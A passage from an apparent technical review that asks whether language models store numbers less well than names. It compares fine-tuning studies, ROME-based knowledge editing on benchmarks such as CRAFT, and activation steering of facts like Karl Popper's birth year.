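The grading may have been more lenient for names and feelings than for numbers. For the questions about 2024 events, the grader was prompted to judge whether a reply is "consistent with the answer key", and the paper describes no special rule for numbers. With such a prompt, a grader might accept "other brachiopods of the same period" for *Nicolella*, or "delight" for "a surge of exhilaration", but would be unlikely to accept 912 for 578.

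The effect of lenient grading depends on the training. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They graded each answer both strictly, requiring exactly what the question asked for, and leniently, accepting any reply that contained the relevant fact. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones after training that repeated one statement of the fact in two formats, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on 24 varied examples per fact. Gemini's question-and-answer data, with about 39 pairs per fact, are more like the varied examples, so leniency may have mattered less there.

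O'Neill and colleagues don't separate numerical answers from others, but their test questions offer a good way to do so. One invented fact is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Two of the five questions about it require the temperature, and the other three require only that cold makes the metal melt. If models lose numbers more easily than other information, they should get the temperature wrong but still answer that cold melts the metal. Comparing the two groups of questions would hold the subject, the training text and the number of exposures constant.

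The pairs that Zhao and colleagues wrote would also allow a fairer comparison than their open questions. A researcher could show the fine-tuned model both versions of each fact and ask which is true. A model that had learned nothing would score 50 percent on both yellow cards and fossils, and grading would require no interpretation. If the model still did worse on numbers, neither guessing nor lenient grading could explain the gap. A smaller gap than on the open questions would be harder to interpret, because recognizing a number is easier than producing it.

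### Codes that have no size

Another way to test the explanations is to teach a model digit strings that don't measure anything. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) did this in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, using 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease. Each term has a seven-digit code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination). The vocabulary contains 18,961 terms, so picking out one code takes about 14 bits even for a model that knows which codes exist.

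The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using LoRA and five wordings of each question. Training ran for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, so each code appeared about 100 times. The model gave 2.8 percent of the codes correctly at the start and had learned 71.9 percent by the end. The researchers counted a code as learned once the model had produced it in any epoch, so the 71.9 percent could include some codes that it could no longer produce by the end.

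The model learned codes much faster when it already had some knowledge of them. Before fine-tuning, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each term, letting the model choose less likely tokens some of the time. If at least one answer was right, they classed the code as latent knowledge, even if the model's usual answer was wrong. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn codes with latent knowledge and 11.4 epochs to learn the others. By epoch 20 it had learned 98.4 percent of the first group and 69.7 percent of the second. These figures imply that the model had latent knowledge of only about 8 percent of the codes, so it learned most of them almost from scratch.

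The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how common the terms and codes were. At a given point in training, the model was on average about 2.6 times as likely to learn a code if it had latent knowledge of that code. It also learned codes faster if they appeared often in biomedical articles, but how often the term appeared made no clear difference.

These results count against the idea that models have trouble with numbers only because they represent size poorly. The codes don't represent sizes, yet more than a quarter of them remained unlearned after about 100 exposures. It's less clear whether codes are harder to learn than names, because Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi didn't teach the model any names for comparison.

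Comparing fine-tuning results across studies could be misleading, even when the model is the same. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. After ten epochs, the model could answer essentially all of 500 questions it had previously got wrong, and 98 percent of 3,000, compared with 71.9 percent of 800 codes. The difference could come from the training settings or the scoring and have nothing to do with digits. Pletenev and colleagues used a learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, a hundred times higher than the starting rate used for the codes. They tested the model on the same questions it had trained on and accepted any reply that contained the right words or an alias. They don't report results for numbers and names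 separately.

The effect of latent knowledge suggests another reason why categorical facts might be easier for Gemini. It could not have learned from earlier text that a fictional referee issued 317 yellow cards. But its training data may well have included text about *Nicolella* and other fossils from the same rocks. That text would not contain the invented fact, but it might make the fact easier to learn as well as to guess. Zhao and colleagues could estimate this effect by sampling many answers from Gemini before fine-tuning, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did with Llama.

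Fine-tuning can also help a model recall facts it already knows. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 codes from another vocabulary, the Gene Ontology, and withheld 400 more. Of the 379 withheld codes it initially got wrong, it gave 5.8 percent correctly at some point during training. A term gives little clue to its code, so the model probably already knew some of these codes. Latent knowledge did make these successes more likely.

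### Small models that learned numbers as well as names

Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison of numerical and categorical facts on a newer model of similar capability. The closest study to a replication uses much smaller models and suggests the opposite. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, on invented capitals, currencies, founders, populations and birth years in a single training run. In the main training setup, the model saw each fact only about eleven times, always as a plain statement such as "The capital of X is Y."

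The researchers then checked whether the model would finish the statement correctly, and whether it could give the same answer when prompted in two other forms. One form ended with a colon ("The capital of X:"), and the other looked like a list entry ("- Capital of X:"). The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from a model trained only on plain statements.

| Kind of fact | Statement, as in training | Statement ending in a colon | List entry |
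|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 98.3 | 20.0 | 0.2 |
| Currency | 99.5 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| Founder | 99.2 | 29.9 | 0.1 |
| Population | 99.1 | 27.6 | 3.8 |
| Birth year | 98.7 | 52.2 | 34.4 |

When the test repeated the training statement, the model gave populations and birth years about as accurately as names. All five scores are so close to 100 percent that a modest difference in difficulty wouldn't show. With 200 facts of each kind, the highest and lowest scores differ by only two or three facts. The other forms leave more room for a gap, but on those the model was much more accurate on birth years than on names. On the list form, a larger version of the model, with 1.4 billion weights, got 68.5 percent of birth years, 24.8 percent of populations and 11.9 percent of capitals right.

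Jang and colleagues attribute the advantage of birth years to the colon, saying that after a colon the model produces a year more readily than other answers. The years were also unusually easy to write because the researchers chose only years between 1000 and 2099 that fit in a single token, so the model never had to build one from separate digits. They don't say how many tokens the populations took.

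The names in this experiment had less of an advantage than Gemini's categorical facts. An invented country gives no clue to its invented capital, so a model that hasn't learned the answer is unlikely to guess it. The scoring was equally strict for names and numbers. If easy guesses and a lenient grader caused much of the gap in Gemini, the gap should shrink or vanish under these conditions, and it did. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. Pythia learned 200 facts about each of five properties, so it saw many examples of "The population of X is" followed by a population. Gemini learned a different property for nearly every number, from yellow cards to donors. Most of Pythia's training also adjusted all the weights, whereas Gemini's used LoRA.

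The results show that language models can learn numbers by fine-tuning. Even a very small model can learn hundreds of them from about eleven exposures each, at least when the answers are short and the test resembles the training text.

Fine-tuned facts, like those from the main training, can be stored without being easy to retrieve. In a separate run on capitals alone, the statement-only model got none of the answers right when asked in the list form. Jang and colleagues then replaced its activation just before the answer with one taken from the statement form, and it got 96 percent right. Training the model beforehand on unrelated facts in five different forms also helped. In the experiment with all five kinds of fact, this raised accuracy on the list form to at least 97 percent for every kind, including numbers.

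Gemini's errors could therefore be failures of retrieval too. Its accuracy was generally higher when the test resembled the training format, as we would expect if the models had stored facts that they couldn't always retrieve. Zhao and colleagues report averages for each test and don't track individual facts across tests, so we don't know whether the model that wrote 912 in the blank would have answered 578 to a direct question.

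## Editing official statistics into a model's weights

During fine-tuning, Gemini was trained on each invented fact thousands of times. Knowledge editing is meant to replace a fact in one step. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), works almost perfectly when it changes one name at a time. But when researchers at Peking University used it to put hundreds of figures from Chinese company accounts into Llama 3.1, its edit success was only 4.25 percent. Much of this failure probably has other causes, so it is weaker evidence that numbers resist editing than it appears.

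### How ROME replaces a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In their example, the subject is the Space Needle, and an edit changes the object from Seattle to Paris.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model retrieves facts about a subject. They took 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then reran the model with the same noise, restoring one activation at a time to its original value. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these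 modules retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

The last step in a feed-forward module multiplies the module's input by a weight matrix, W. ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table. The input is a "key" that identifies the subject, and the output is a "value" that carries facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

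1. It finds the key, k, by running the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the inputs to W at the last token.
2. It searches for a value, v, that makes the model continue "The Space Needle is located in" with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" much as they were, so that the tower doesn't become something else.
3. It replaces W with W + (v − Wk)uᵀ/(uᵀk). Here u = C⁻¹k, and C summarizes the keys that occur in a large sample of Wikipedia text.

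Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For any other key j, the output shifts by uᵀj/uᵀk times the shift for k. Suppose u and k are both (1, 0). The edit doesn't affect a subject with the key (0, 1), but a subject with the key (0.9, 0.44) gets 90 percent of the change. So ROME leaves other facts unchanged only if their subjects have sufficiently different keys.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by editing 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. ROME made the new object more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases when they reworded the prompt.

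### When the new object is a number

The object in this procedure can be a number such as "23.07" as well as a name such as "Paris", because the search for v needs only a string of tokens whose probability it can raise. But Meng and colleagues note that they didn't investigate numerical knowledge, and numbers could cause problems in several ways.

When an edit inserts a familiar name, the model can draw on what it already knows about that name. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. The new value vector apparently activated a representation the model already had. A model has probably never seen a figure such as 3,033,060.78, so the vector would have to specify the digits one after another. Years may be easier to edit, because models already represent them in a form that steering can shift.

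The search is also limited to 20 attempts to improve v. It ends earlier if the loss falls to 0.05, which means a probability of about 95 percent for the whole answer if the penalty is negligible. A long number, or a long name that is hard to predict from its first tokens, could use up the 20 attempts before the loss falls that far.

Statistics also tend to share subjects. One company has assets, liabilities and cash flow, each with a new value every year, while ROME computes its key from the subject alone. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, edited two facts in the open model GPT-J with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads changes over several layers. When both facts had the same subject, the two keys were almost identical, and the edited model gave the first new answer much less reliably than when the subjects differed. This is expected from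 ROME's formula, because a later edit with nearly the same key shifts the earlier output by almost the full amount. The problem affects names as well, but it will arise more often with statistics.

### Benchmarks made of names

Most tests of knowledge editing couldn't have revealed a problem with numbers, because they contain few or none. Meng and colleagues took their false facts from their own benchmark, CounterFact. It has 21,919 of them, about such things as a person's native language or field of work. Every answer is a Wikidata entity, and none is a number or date. The average relation has 60 different answers. If all are equally likely, picking one takes about 6 bits, while picking one of the 9,000 possible four-digit figures, such as 23.07, takes about 13.

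In *AKEW*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected 1,067 real changes from Wikidata, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister, to test editing under more realistic conditions. They kept only relations whose answers are Wikidata items, and left out types such as book numbers and map coordinates because they considered updates to them "less meaningful for editing". This rule also excludes populations, prices and dates, which Wikidata does not store as items. Populations change every year, so they are among the facts that most need updating.

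Duan and colleagues' benchmark, S²RKE, contains 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects. Of its 43 relations, 12 have numerical answers. Four of these are dates, such as the year of a person's birth, and eight are quantities, such as a book's length in pages or a place's area. However, they don't report results by type of answer.

They also use the same test of success as CounterFact, which requires only that the new answer become more probable than the old one. One of their edits changes the release year of the film *Double Xposure* from 2012 to 1910. The edit counts as successful if the model then considers 1910 more probable than 2012, even if it would actually write 1995. When a number has thousands of plausible values, passing this test doesn't show that the model has learned the new one.

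### China's money supply and company accounts

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Peking University benchmark CRAFT, which consists entirely of numbers, in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*. They chose official figures mainly because these were too recent or obscure for models to know. One part has 4,468 monthly figures for 221 indicators from China's National Bureau of Statistics. The other has 7,800 figures from the 2023 and 2024 accounts of 390 listed companies.

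The questions are in Chinese. One is about M2, a broad measure of the money supply, at the end of July 2024. The answer is 3,033,060.78, in units of 100 million yuan. Another is about the total assets of Sanyou Medical in 2024, which were 23.07 in the same units.

Tang and colleagues compared several methods on 500 pairs of edits from each part. LoRA fine-tunes the model on the new facts. WISE stores edits in a separate set of weights, which it switches on or off for each question. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the edit in the prompt with worked examples of how to use it. LTE also puts edits in the prompt, but first fine-tunes the model to follow them. Tang and colleagues also ran most of the methods on older benchmarks, where most answers are names. The table gives edit success for Llama 3.1 8B in percent.

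| Method | CRAFT statistics | CRAFT company accounts | ZsRE | WikiData, recent facts | WikiData, false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.59 | 4.25 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| LoRA | 47.93 | 44.19 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| WISE | 47.54 | 32.66 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| LTE | 97.90 | 80.68 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| IKE | 99.82 | 99.98 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 91.3 |

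IKE's results show that Llama, like Gemini, can reproduce these numbers when they are in its prompt. Any difficulty must therefore come from storing the numbers in the weights or retrieving them from there.

WISE allows the most useful comparison, because it stores edits in weights and has results on both numerical and name-heavy data. It did worse on company accounts than on any of the older benchmarks, but about as well on statistics as on false facts from WikiData. Its scores on the name-heavy benchmarks differ by more than 20 points, and on another, made from biographies, it reached 84.5 percent. Because scores vary that much among benchmarks of the same general kind, a low score on one set of numbers is weak evidence about numbers in general.

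Llama could also answer more of the questions in the older benchmarks before any editing. It correctly answered 22.45 percent of a larger set of ZsRE questions, but only 0.30 percent of the questions about statistics and 0.14 percent of the questions about company accounts. Fine-tuning is faster when a model already has some knowledge of the answer, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found with disease codes, and the same may be true of editing.

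Language doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Tang and colleagues repeated the CRAFT tests on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, a Chinese model that might be expected to handle questions in Chinese better. ROME scored higher on it, with 35.06 percent on statistics and 9.75 percent on company accounts, but LoRA and WISE scored lower. Qwen was also the smaller model, so this is only a rough check.

### From two edits to a debt ratio

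Changing a number should also change whatever follows from it. CRAFT tests this portability with paired edits. Tang and colleagues edited a company's total assets and total liabilities into the model, then asked for its ratio of debt to assets. Sanyou Medical's total assets in 2024 were 23.07 and its total liabilities were 2.58, so the right answer was 11.2 percent. For the national statistics, they asked how much an indicator had changed in a year. M2 was 2,854,031.56 in July 2023, so the right answer for July 2024 is an increase of 179,029.22.

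Portability is different for names because the model can combine an edited name with facts it already knows. If an edit changes the British prime minister, the model can identify the prime minister's new spouse from what it already knows about the new person. To give the new debt ratio, it needs successful edits to two figures and then has to divide one by the other.

Small errors can also grow in calculations, especially in subtraction. An error of 1 percent in M2 for July 2024 would change the calculated increase by 17 percent. By contrast, if the edit to Sanyou's liabilities failed and the model used the 2023 figure of 2.19, it would get a ratio of 9.5 percent, which is close to the correct one.

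With IKE, Llama scored nearly perfectly on the edits themselves, but 43.03 percent on changes in statistics and 40.71 percent on company ratios and similar calculations. Tang and colleagues' method, KEDAS, performed best. It stores edits outside the model, retrieves up to three that seem relevant, and gives them to a model fine-tuned to use them. It scored 81.20 percent on changes in statistics but only 55.95 percent on the company calculations. Neither method stores the figures in the weights, so these errors must come from retrieving the wrong figures or from the arithmetic. A low portability score after a numerical edit is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to store the number.

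Even a successful edit may also not change the model's underlying knowledge of a quantity. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed an actress's native language from French to English, then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited model still answered "English". All nine editing methods they tried failed such tests on all four datasets. The methods also did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. Liu and colleagues suspect that editing often creates a shortcut from the subject to the new word, bypassing the meaning of the question.

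CRAFT has no questions that ask a model to compare an edited number with other numbers, which would be a more revealing version of this test. For example, after changing Sanyou's assets to 23.07, one could ask whether they exceeded 20 or were larger than another company's. A model that had learned only to write "23.07" after the company's name would probably fail.

### Hundreds of edits to the same model

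A simpler explanation for ROME's low scores in the table is that Tang and colleagues applied the edits one after another to the same model and tested it only at the end. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to edit a single fact.

Long sequences of edits can also ruin edits to names. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied ROME to a reasoning model built on Llama, using questions from ZsRE. The model gave the new answer 36 percent of the time after a single edit but only 1 percent after a sequence of them, below the 3 percent it had scored before any editing. Two other methods that change the weights, RECT and MEND, fell from 37 and 36 percent to zero. AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to directions that should interfere less with existing knowledge, scored 43 percent after a single edit and 46 percent after a sequence.

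Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A layer's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction is about 100 million times as strong as the weakest. A change that is tiny compared with the strong directions can therefore overwhelm the weak ones, and the damage builds up with each edit. They call this a hypothesis, but they also measured how quickly the layer's main directions moved. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity between the ten strongest directions and the original ones was 0.97 after ten ROME edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50.

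CRAFT's tests used the same model and involved up to 1,000 edits. If ROME damaged the model as quickly there, the model would have been severely damaged long before the last statistic was edited. ROME's scores on the edited questions about statistics support this. They were exactly 21.59 percent both with the indicators' Chinese names and after Tang and colleagues replaced those names with English ones. That could happen if the model was writing much the same thing whatever the question.

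Tang and colleagues also saw edits that mostly involve names fail when made one after another. On the two WikiData benchmarks, MEMIT's edit success was 1.91 percent for recent facts and 0.75 percent for false ones, both lower than ROME's 4.25 percent on company accounts. AlphaEdit reached 20.60 and 5.91 percent, respectively. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported a similar result for ROME. After 10,000 edits from ZsRE, GPT-J gave the new answer 21.0 percent of the time, compared with 26.4 percent before any editing. MEMIT, which can make many edits at once, reached 96.7 percent on the same facts. So how researchers apply edits can matter far more than any plausible difference between numbers and names.

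The way CRAFT pairs its edits adds to the problem. The two company figures in a pair belong to the same company, and all the national statistics are about China. Tang and colleagues don't say which words they gave ROME as the subject, but if they used the company's name, every company figure shared a key with at least one other. In CounterFact, the average subject has only 1.1 facts. CRAFT therefore exposes ROME to the interference that Duan and colleagues found, which CounterFact mostly avoids.

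The obvious remedy is to edit one statistic, test it, and restore the original model before editing the next. Tang and colleagues did this with the older benchmarks on Llama 2, and ROME's edit success rate was 96.0 to 98.5 percent. They don't report the same test for CRAFT, though it would show directly whether ROME can store a number at all.

### Credit for half-right numbers

Tang and colleagues define edit success as exact match, but the scores for numbers must include partial credit. Under exact match, IKE's score of 99.98 percent on company accounts would mean one failure in about 5,000 edits, but the test included at most 1,000. CRAFT also checks whether editing has damaged the model's single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions. Those scores are all multiples of 0.2 percent, which fits 500 questions marked right or wrong, while the scores for numbers don't follow this pattern.

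WISE's results also support this conclusion. It scored 32.66 percent on company figures and 34.41 percent on the calculations based on them. Each calculation needs two figures, so under exact-match scoring, a model that could reproduce a third of the figures would probably get no more than a third of the calculations right.

The partial credit probably comes from teacher forcing, a common way of scoring edits. For each token in the correct answer, the scorer supplies the correct text before it and checks whether the model would choose that token, rather than letting the model write the whole answer itself. The score is the average across tokens. Tang and colleagues don't mention teacher forcing, but they ran their tests with EasyEdit, a standard software package for editing, and teacher forcing produces this kind of token-by-token credit.

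Suppose an edit has failed and the model still gives Sanyou Medical's assets as 22.61, the 2023 figure. In a model that groups digits, the correct answer, 23.07, has three tokens: "23", the decimal point and "07". Teacher forcing could then go as follows.

| What the scorer supplies | Correct next token | Model's choice | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 23 | 22 | 0 |
| The question and "23" | . | . | 1 |
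| The question and "23." | 07 | 61 | 0 |

In this example, the model gets a third of the credit for predicting a decimal point. A model that has learned only the format of the answers could get this much. WISE's 32.66 percent on company accounts is suspiciously close to a third, although the real mixture of answers is more varied than this example. Tang and colleagues don't report how the unedited model would have scored, so we can't tell how much of any score is due to the edits. ROME's 4.25 percent is so low that the edited model can't have been predicting even the decimal points reliably, which is another sign that it was broken.

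With one token per digit, the effect can be larger. A model that gives Popper's birth year as 1903 would get three of the four digits right and score 75 percent. If it gave his birthplace as Graz, it would score zero, assuming "Vienna" is one token. Teacher forcing can thus make numbers look easier to edit than short names.

The scorer also doesn't check whether the model would have stopped at the right place. An extra word after a name usually does no harm, but an extra digit at the end of a whole number makes it about ten times too large.

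Because answers can earn partial credit, LoRA's score of 47.93 percent on statistics could mean that nearly half of the figures were completely right, or that none were. If each figure had five tokens, and each token independently had a 47.93 percent chance of being right, only 2.5 percent of the figures would be completely right. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the true share could be much higher. IKE's score of 99.82 percent is much less ambiguous. A wrong five-token answer loses at least a fifth of its credit, so if every answer had five tokens, at least 99 percent were completely right.

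Scores for names also fall when models have to write the answer without teacher forcing. Ren and colleagues let edited models write freely and had another model judge the answers. On single edits, all the methods that changed the weights scored much lower than the nearly perfect results in earlier papers. According to Liu and colleagues, other researchers also found that some methods did far worse without teacher forcing. Rescoring CRAFT this way would lower the results for numbers, but a fair comparison would require rescoring the names too.

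### Whether longer answers are harder to edit

ROME, LoRA and WISE all scored higher on CRAFT's national statistics than on its company accounts, with both Llama and Qwen. In the examples Tang and colleagues give, the statistics have seven to nine digits and the accounts have three to five. This suggests that the length of a number is not the main obstacle to editing it.

ROME doesn't seem to have trouble with long text answers either. In WikiBio, the benchmark made from biographies, the new answer is a whole sentence. When Tang and colleagues edited one fact at a time, ROME scored 96.0 percent on WikiBio and 96.7 percent on ZsRE, where answers are usually short.

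Partial credit weakens both findings. Any fluent model would predict many of the words in a long sentence after seeing the beginning, and a long number gives the model more correct digits to build on. The results show only that long answers can score well with partial credit, not that a model could write them from start to finish.

A cleaner test would vary only the number of digits in a single fact. Researchers could edit Sanyou's assets to 23, 23.1 and 23.07 in separate copies of the original model. If edit success fell with each added digit when the model wrote freely, the number's length would be part of the explanation. None of these studies includes such a test.

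### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares edits to numbers and names under equal conditions either. The results from CRAFT suggest that numbers may be harder than names to store in weights, but the long sequences of edits, the shared subjects and the model's lack of prior knowledge all make numbers look harder than they may be. The partial credit could make them look easier.

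S²RKE already contains most of what researchers need for a fair comparison. For the film *Double Xposure*, one edit changes its location from China to Głogów County in Poland, another changes its year from 2012 to 1910, and a third changes its length from 6,300 to 7,200 seconds. Researchers could apply each edit separately to the original model and let the edited model write its answer. Because the subject is the same, ROME would use the same key for all three edits, and only the new value would differ.

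They would still need to choose names and numbers with similar token lengths and similar probabilities before the edit. Even without new experiments, Duan and colleagues could get a first indication by sorting their existing results by type of answer, although their measure requires only that the new answer rank above the old one.

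## Steering a birth year inside the model

Numbers look easier to change than names when researchers steer a model instead of editing its weights. For example, Heinzerling and Inui could make Karl Popper's birth year later or earlier in Llama 2's answers, whereas his birthplace can't be moved up or down in this way. But making the model give a chosen year is much harder than moving the year in the right direction, and attempts to do so have been imprecise so far.

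### Finding a direction for birth years

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) predicted dates and map coordinates from weighted sums of the numbers in Llama 2's activations. Heinzerling and Inui then asked whether a few directions hold most of this information, and whether moving an activation along them changes the model's answers.

They asked the model for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. For each person, they recorded the model's answer and its activation at the last token of the name, about a third of the way through the layers. They then used partial least squares regression, which finds directions along which the activations vary together with the answers. The first direction, or component, has the strongest link to the answers, and each later component adds information that the earlier ones missed. The regression predicts the year from an activation's position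 along these directions. By contrast, the more common principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not that variation is related to birth years.

The researchers measured the fit with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the model's answer, ŷ is the regression's prediction and ȳ is the average answer. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. For birth years in Llama 2 13B, seven components gave an R² of 0.91. The best scores for other properties were 0.84 for death years, 0.82 for latitude, 0.79 for longitude and population, and only 0.43 for elevation.

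Even an R² of 0.91 leaves a typical error of √0.09, or 0.3, standard deviations. The ten birth years that Heinzerling and Inui list as examples run from 1590 to 1957, with a standard deviation of about 107 years. If those are representative, the typical error is about 32 years. Predictions with that error can distinguish people born centuries apart, but not someone born in 1902 from someone born in 1903.

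### What happened to Popper and Zittau

Heinzerling and Inui call a representation monotonic if a larger step along one direction always means a larger value. More exactly, take any three subjects whose values are q₁ > q₂ > q₃ and whose activations are x₁, x₂ and x₃. There must be a single direction u such that

x₁ − x₃ = au and x₂ − x₃ = bu, with a > b > 0.

The definition requires the right order but not proportional spacing. Someone born 50 years after Popper doesn't have to lie five times as far from him as someone born 10 years after.

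To test whether the directions affect answers, the researchers added a multiple of one direction to the activations around the subject's name in five neighboring layers, then let the model answer. They varied only the size of the multiple, or dose. Doses of −1 and 1 correspond to the natural extremes along that direction. The table gives some of Llama 2 13B's answers for two of the birth-year directions and for the main population direction applied to Zittau, a town in eastern Germany.

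| Dose | Popper's birth year, direction 1 | Popper's birth year, direction 5 | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 | 40,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
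| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

Direction 5 always moves the year the right way or leaves it unchanged, but the answers change in jumps, with only eight different years between 1880 and 2012 across 21 published doses. Direction 1 has a less orderly effect, even though it has the strongest link with the model's answers. At doses from −0.4 to −0.7, the model gave Popper's birth year as 1619, and at −0.8 its answer returned to 1888.

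The model's answer for Zittau's population jumps from 40,000 to 10 million at the first step, then to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui point out that the last two were once the populations of China and the Earth. They suspect that the model tends to output such figures because they are common in its training text, but didn't test this.

They measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which misses these leaps because it compares only the order of the doses with the order of the answers. Zittau scores 0.98, the same as Popper on direction 5, although the model ends up giving the town a population as large as the world's. Averaged over 100 subjects, the correlation was 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest property to predict from activations but among the easiest to steer, so predicting a property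 well is clearly different from controlling it well.

### Shifting a year and setting one

Heinzerling and Inui showed that they could shift a model's answer for a birth year up or down, but they didn't try to make it give a chosen year, such as 1937. None of the published doses makes the model give 1937 as Popper's birth year. Finer doses might produce some of the years that the published ones skip, but someone would have to find the right dose for each person separately.

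Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, came closer to setting a year, though they aimed only for the right decade. They had Llama 2 7B continue "[name] was born in 19" and calculated an average decade from the probabilities of the next digit. They then took the activation for someone born in, say, the 1920s and replaced its position along a single direction with that of someone born in the 1980s. If the direction controlled the birth year completely, the answer should have moved to the 1980s.

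Without steering, the mean squared difference between the model's answers and the second person's decade was 13.7, or a typical miss of 37 years. The best direction found by regression reduced it to 7.1, or 27 years, and a direction trained to steer reduced it to 6.4, or 25 years. The answers tended to move toward the second person's decade, but the remaining error is large. If the researchers paired people at random, and the model's unsteered answers vary as much as the true decades, then giving everybody the average decade would give an error of about 6.9, half of 13.7. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues call the control "partial".

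They also found a direction that let them read the birth year but not change it. The direction came from regression without any penalty on large weights, which predicted the years best in the data used to fit it, but steering along it left the error at 13.7.

In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) tried to steer Llama 2 7B toward particular release years for songs, films and books. Modell fitted a curve through the model's activations, with a different steering vector for each year from 1950 to 2020 rather than one fixed direction. An answer within two years of the target counted as a success, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the method can hit an exact year. Modell reports "some success" but gives no overall rate. The results depended heavily on the target decade and on the layer, and steering at layer 20 or later had no effect.

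### The same operation on a name

Shifting has no general counterpart for entity facts, because attributes such as native language and employer have no scale to shift along. Heinzerling and Inui steered latitude, so one could perhaps push Popper's birthplace north and hope that the model names a city north of Vienna, but that would shift a quantity that belongs to the place.

Setting a birth year has a counterpart for birthplaces. Researchers could replace the model's activation for Popper with its activation for someone born in Graz, then see whether the model answers "Graz" when asked where Popper was born. ROME does something similar, but changes the model's weights.

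So the ease of shifting birth years isn't evidence that numbers are easier to change than names. The population of Zittau counts as a success only if the answer just has to move in the right direction, and edits to names are never scored that loosely. None of these studies makes a fair comparison, which would transplant the activation for a person born in Graz in 1937 into the question about Popper and score both the year and the city by exact match.

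### Whether the shift carries over to comparisons

If steering changed only the digits the model writes, it shouldn't affect questions whose answers contain no number. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested this on Llama 3 8B with questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They asked similar questions about death years and latitudes, and kept only subjects whose values the model could state correctly.

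The model was surprisingly poor at these comparisons. With the best of ten prompts, it got 75.6 percent right for birth years, 74.8 percent for death years and 56.0 percent for latitudes. Guessing would get about half right. Five partial least squares components again predicted all three properties with R² above 0.8.

The researchers then pushed the second subject's activation along the main direction. For birth and death years, this changed the yes-or-no answer much more often than a push in a random direction. For latitude, the difference was small. The push worked only in roughly the first half of the layers, and the researchers warn that its success depended heavily on how strong it was.

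This is better evidence than a changed year would be that the model uses the direction as a quantity. But it is still a test of shifting, because a birth year only has to pass the other person's for the right answer to change. The measure also counts every changed answer, including any that the push should not have changed.

### Compressed number scales

Unevenly spaced numbers inside the model could explain some of the jumps. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave models numbers close to successive powers of ten, used PCA to place the resulting activations on a line, and measured how the gaps between them grow. Their index, β, is roughly the ratio of each gap to the one before. On an ordinary number line, β would be 10, because the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100. On a logarithmic scale, where successive powers of ten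 are equally spaced, β is 1. Values below 1 mean even more compression.

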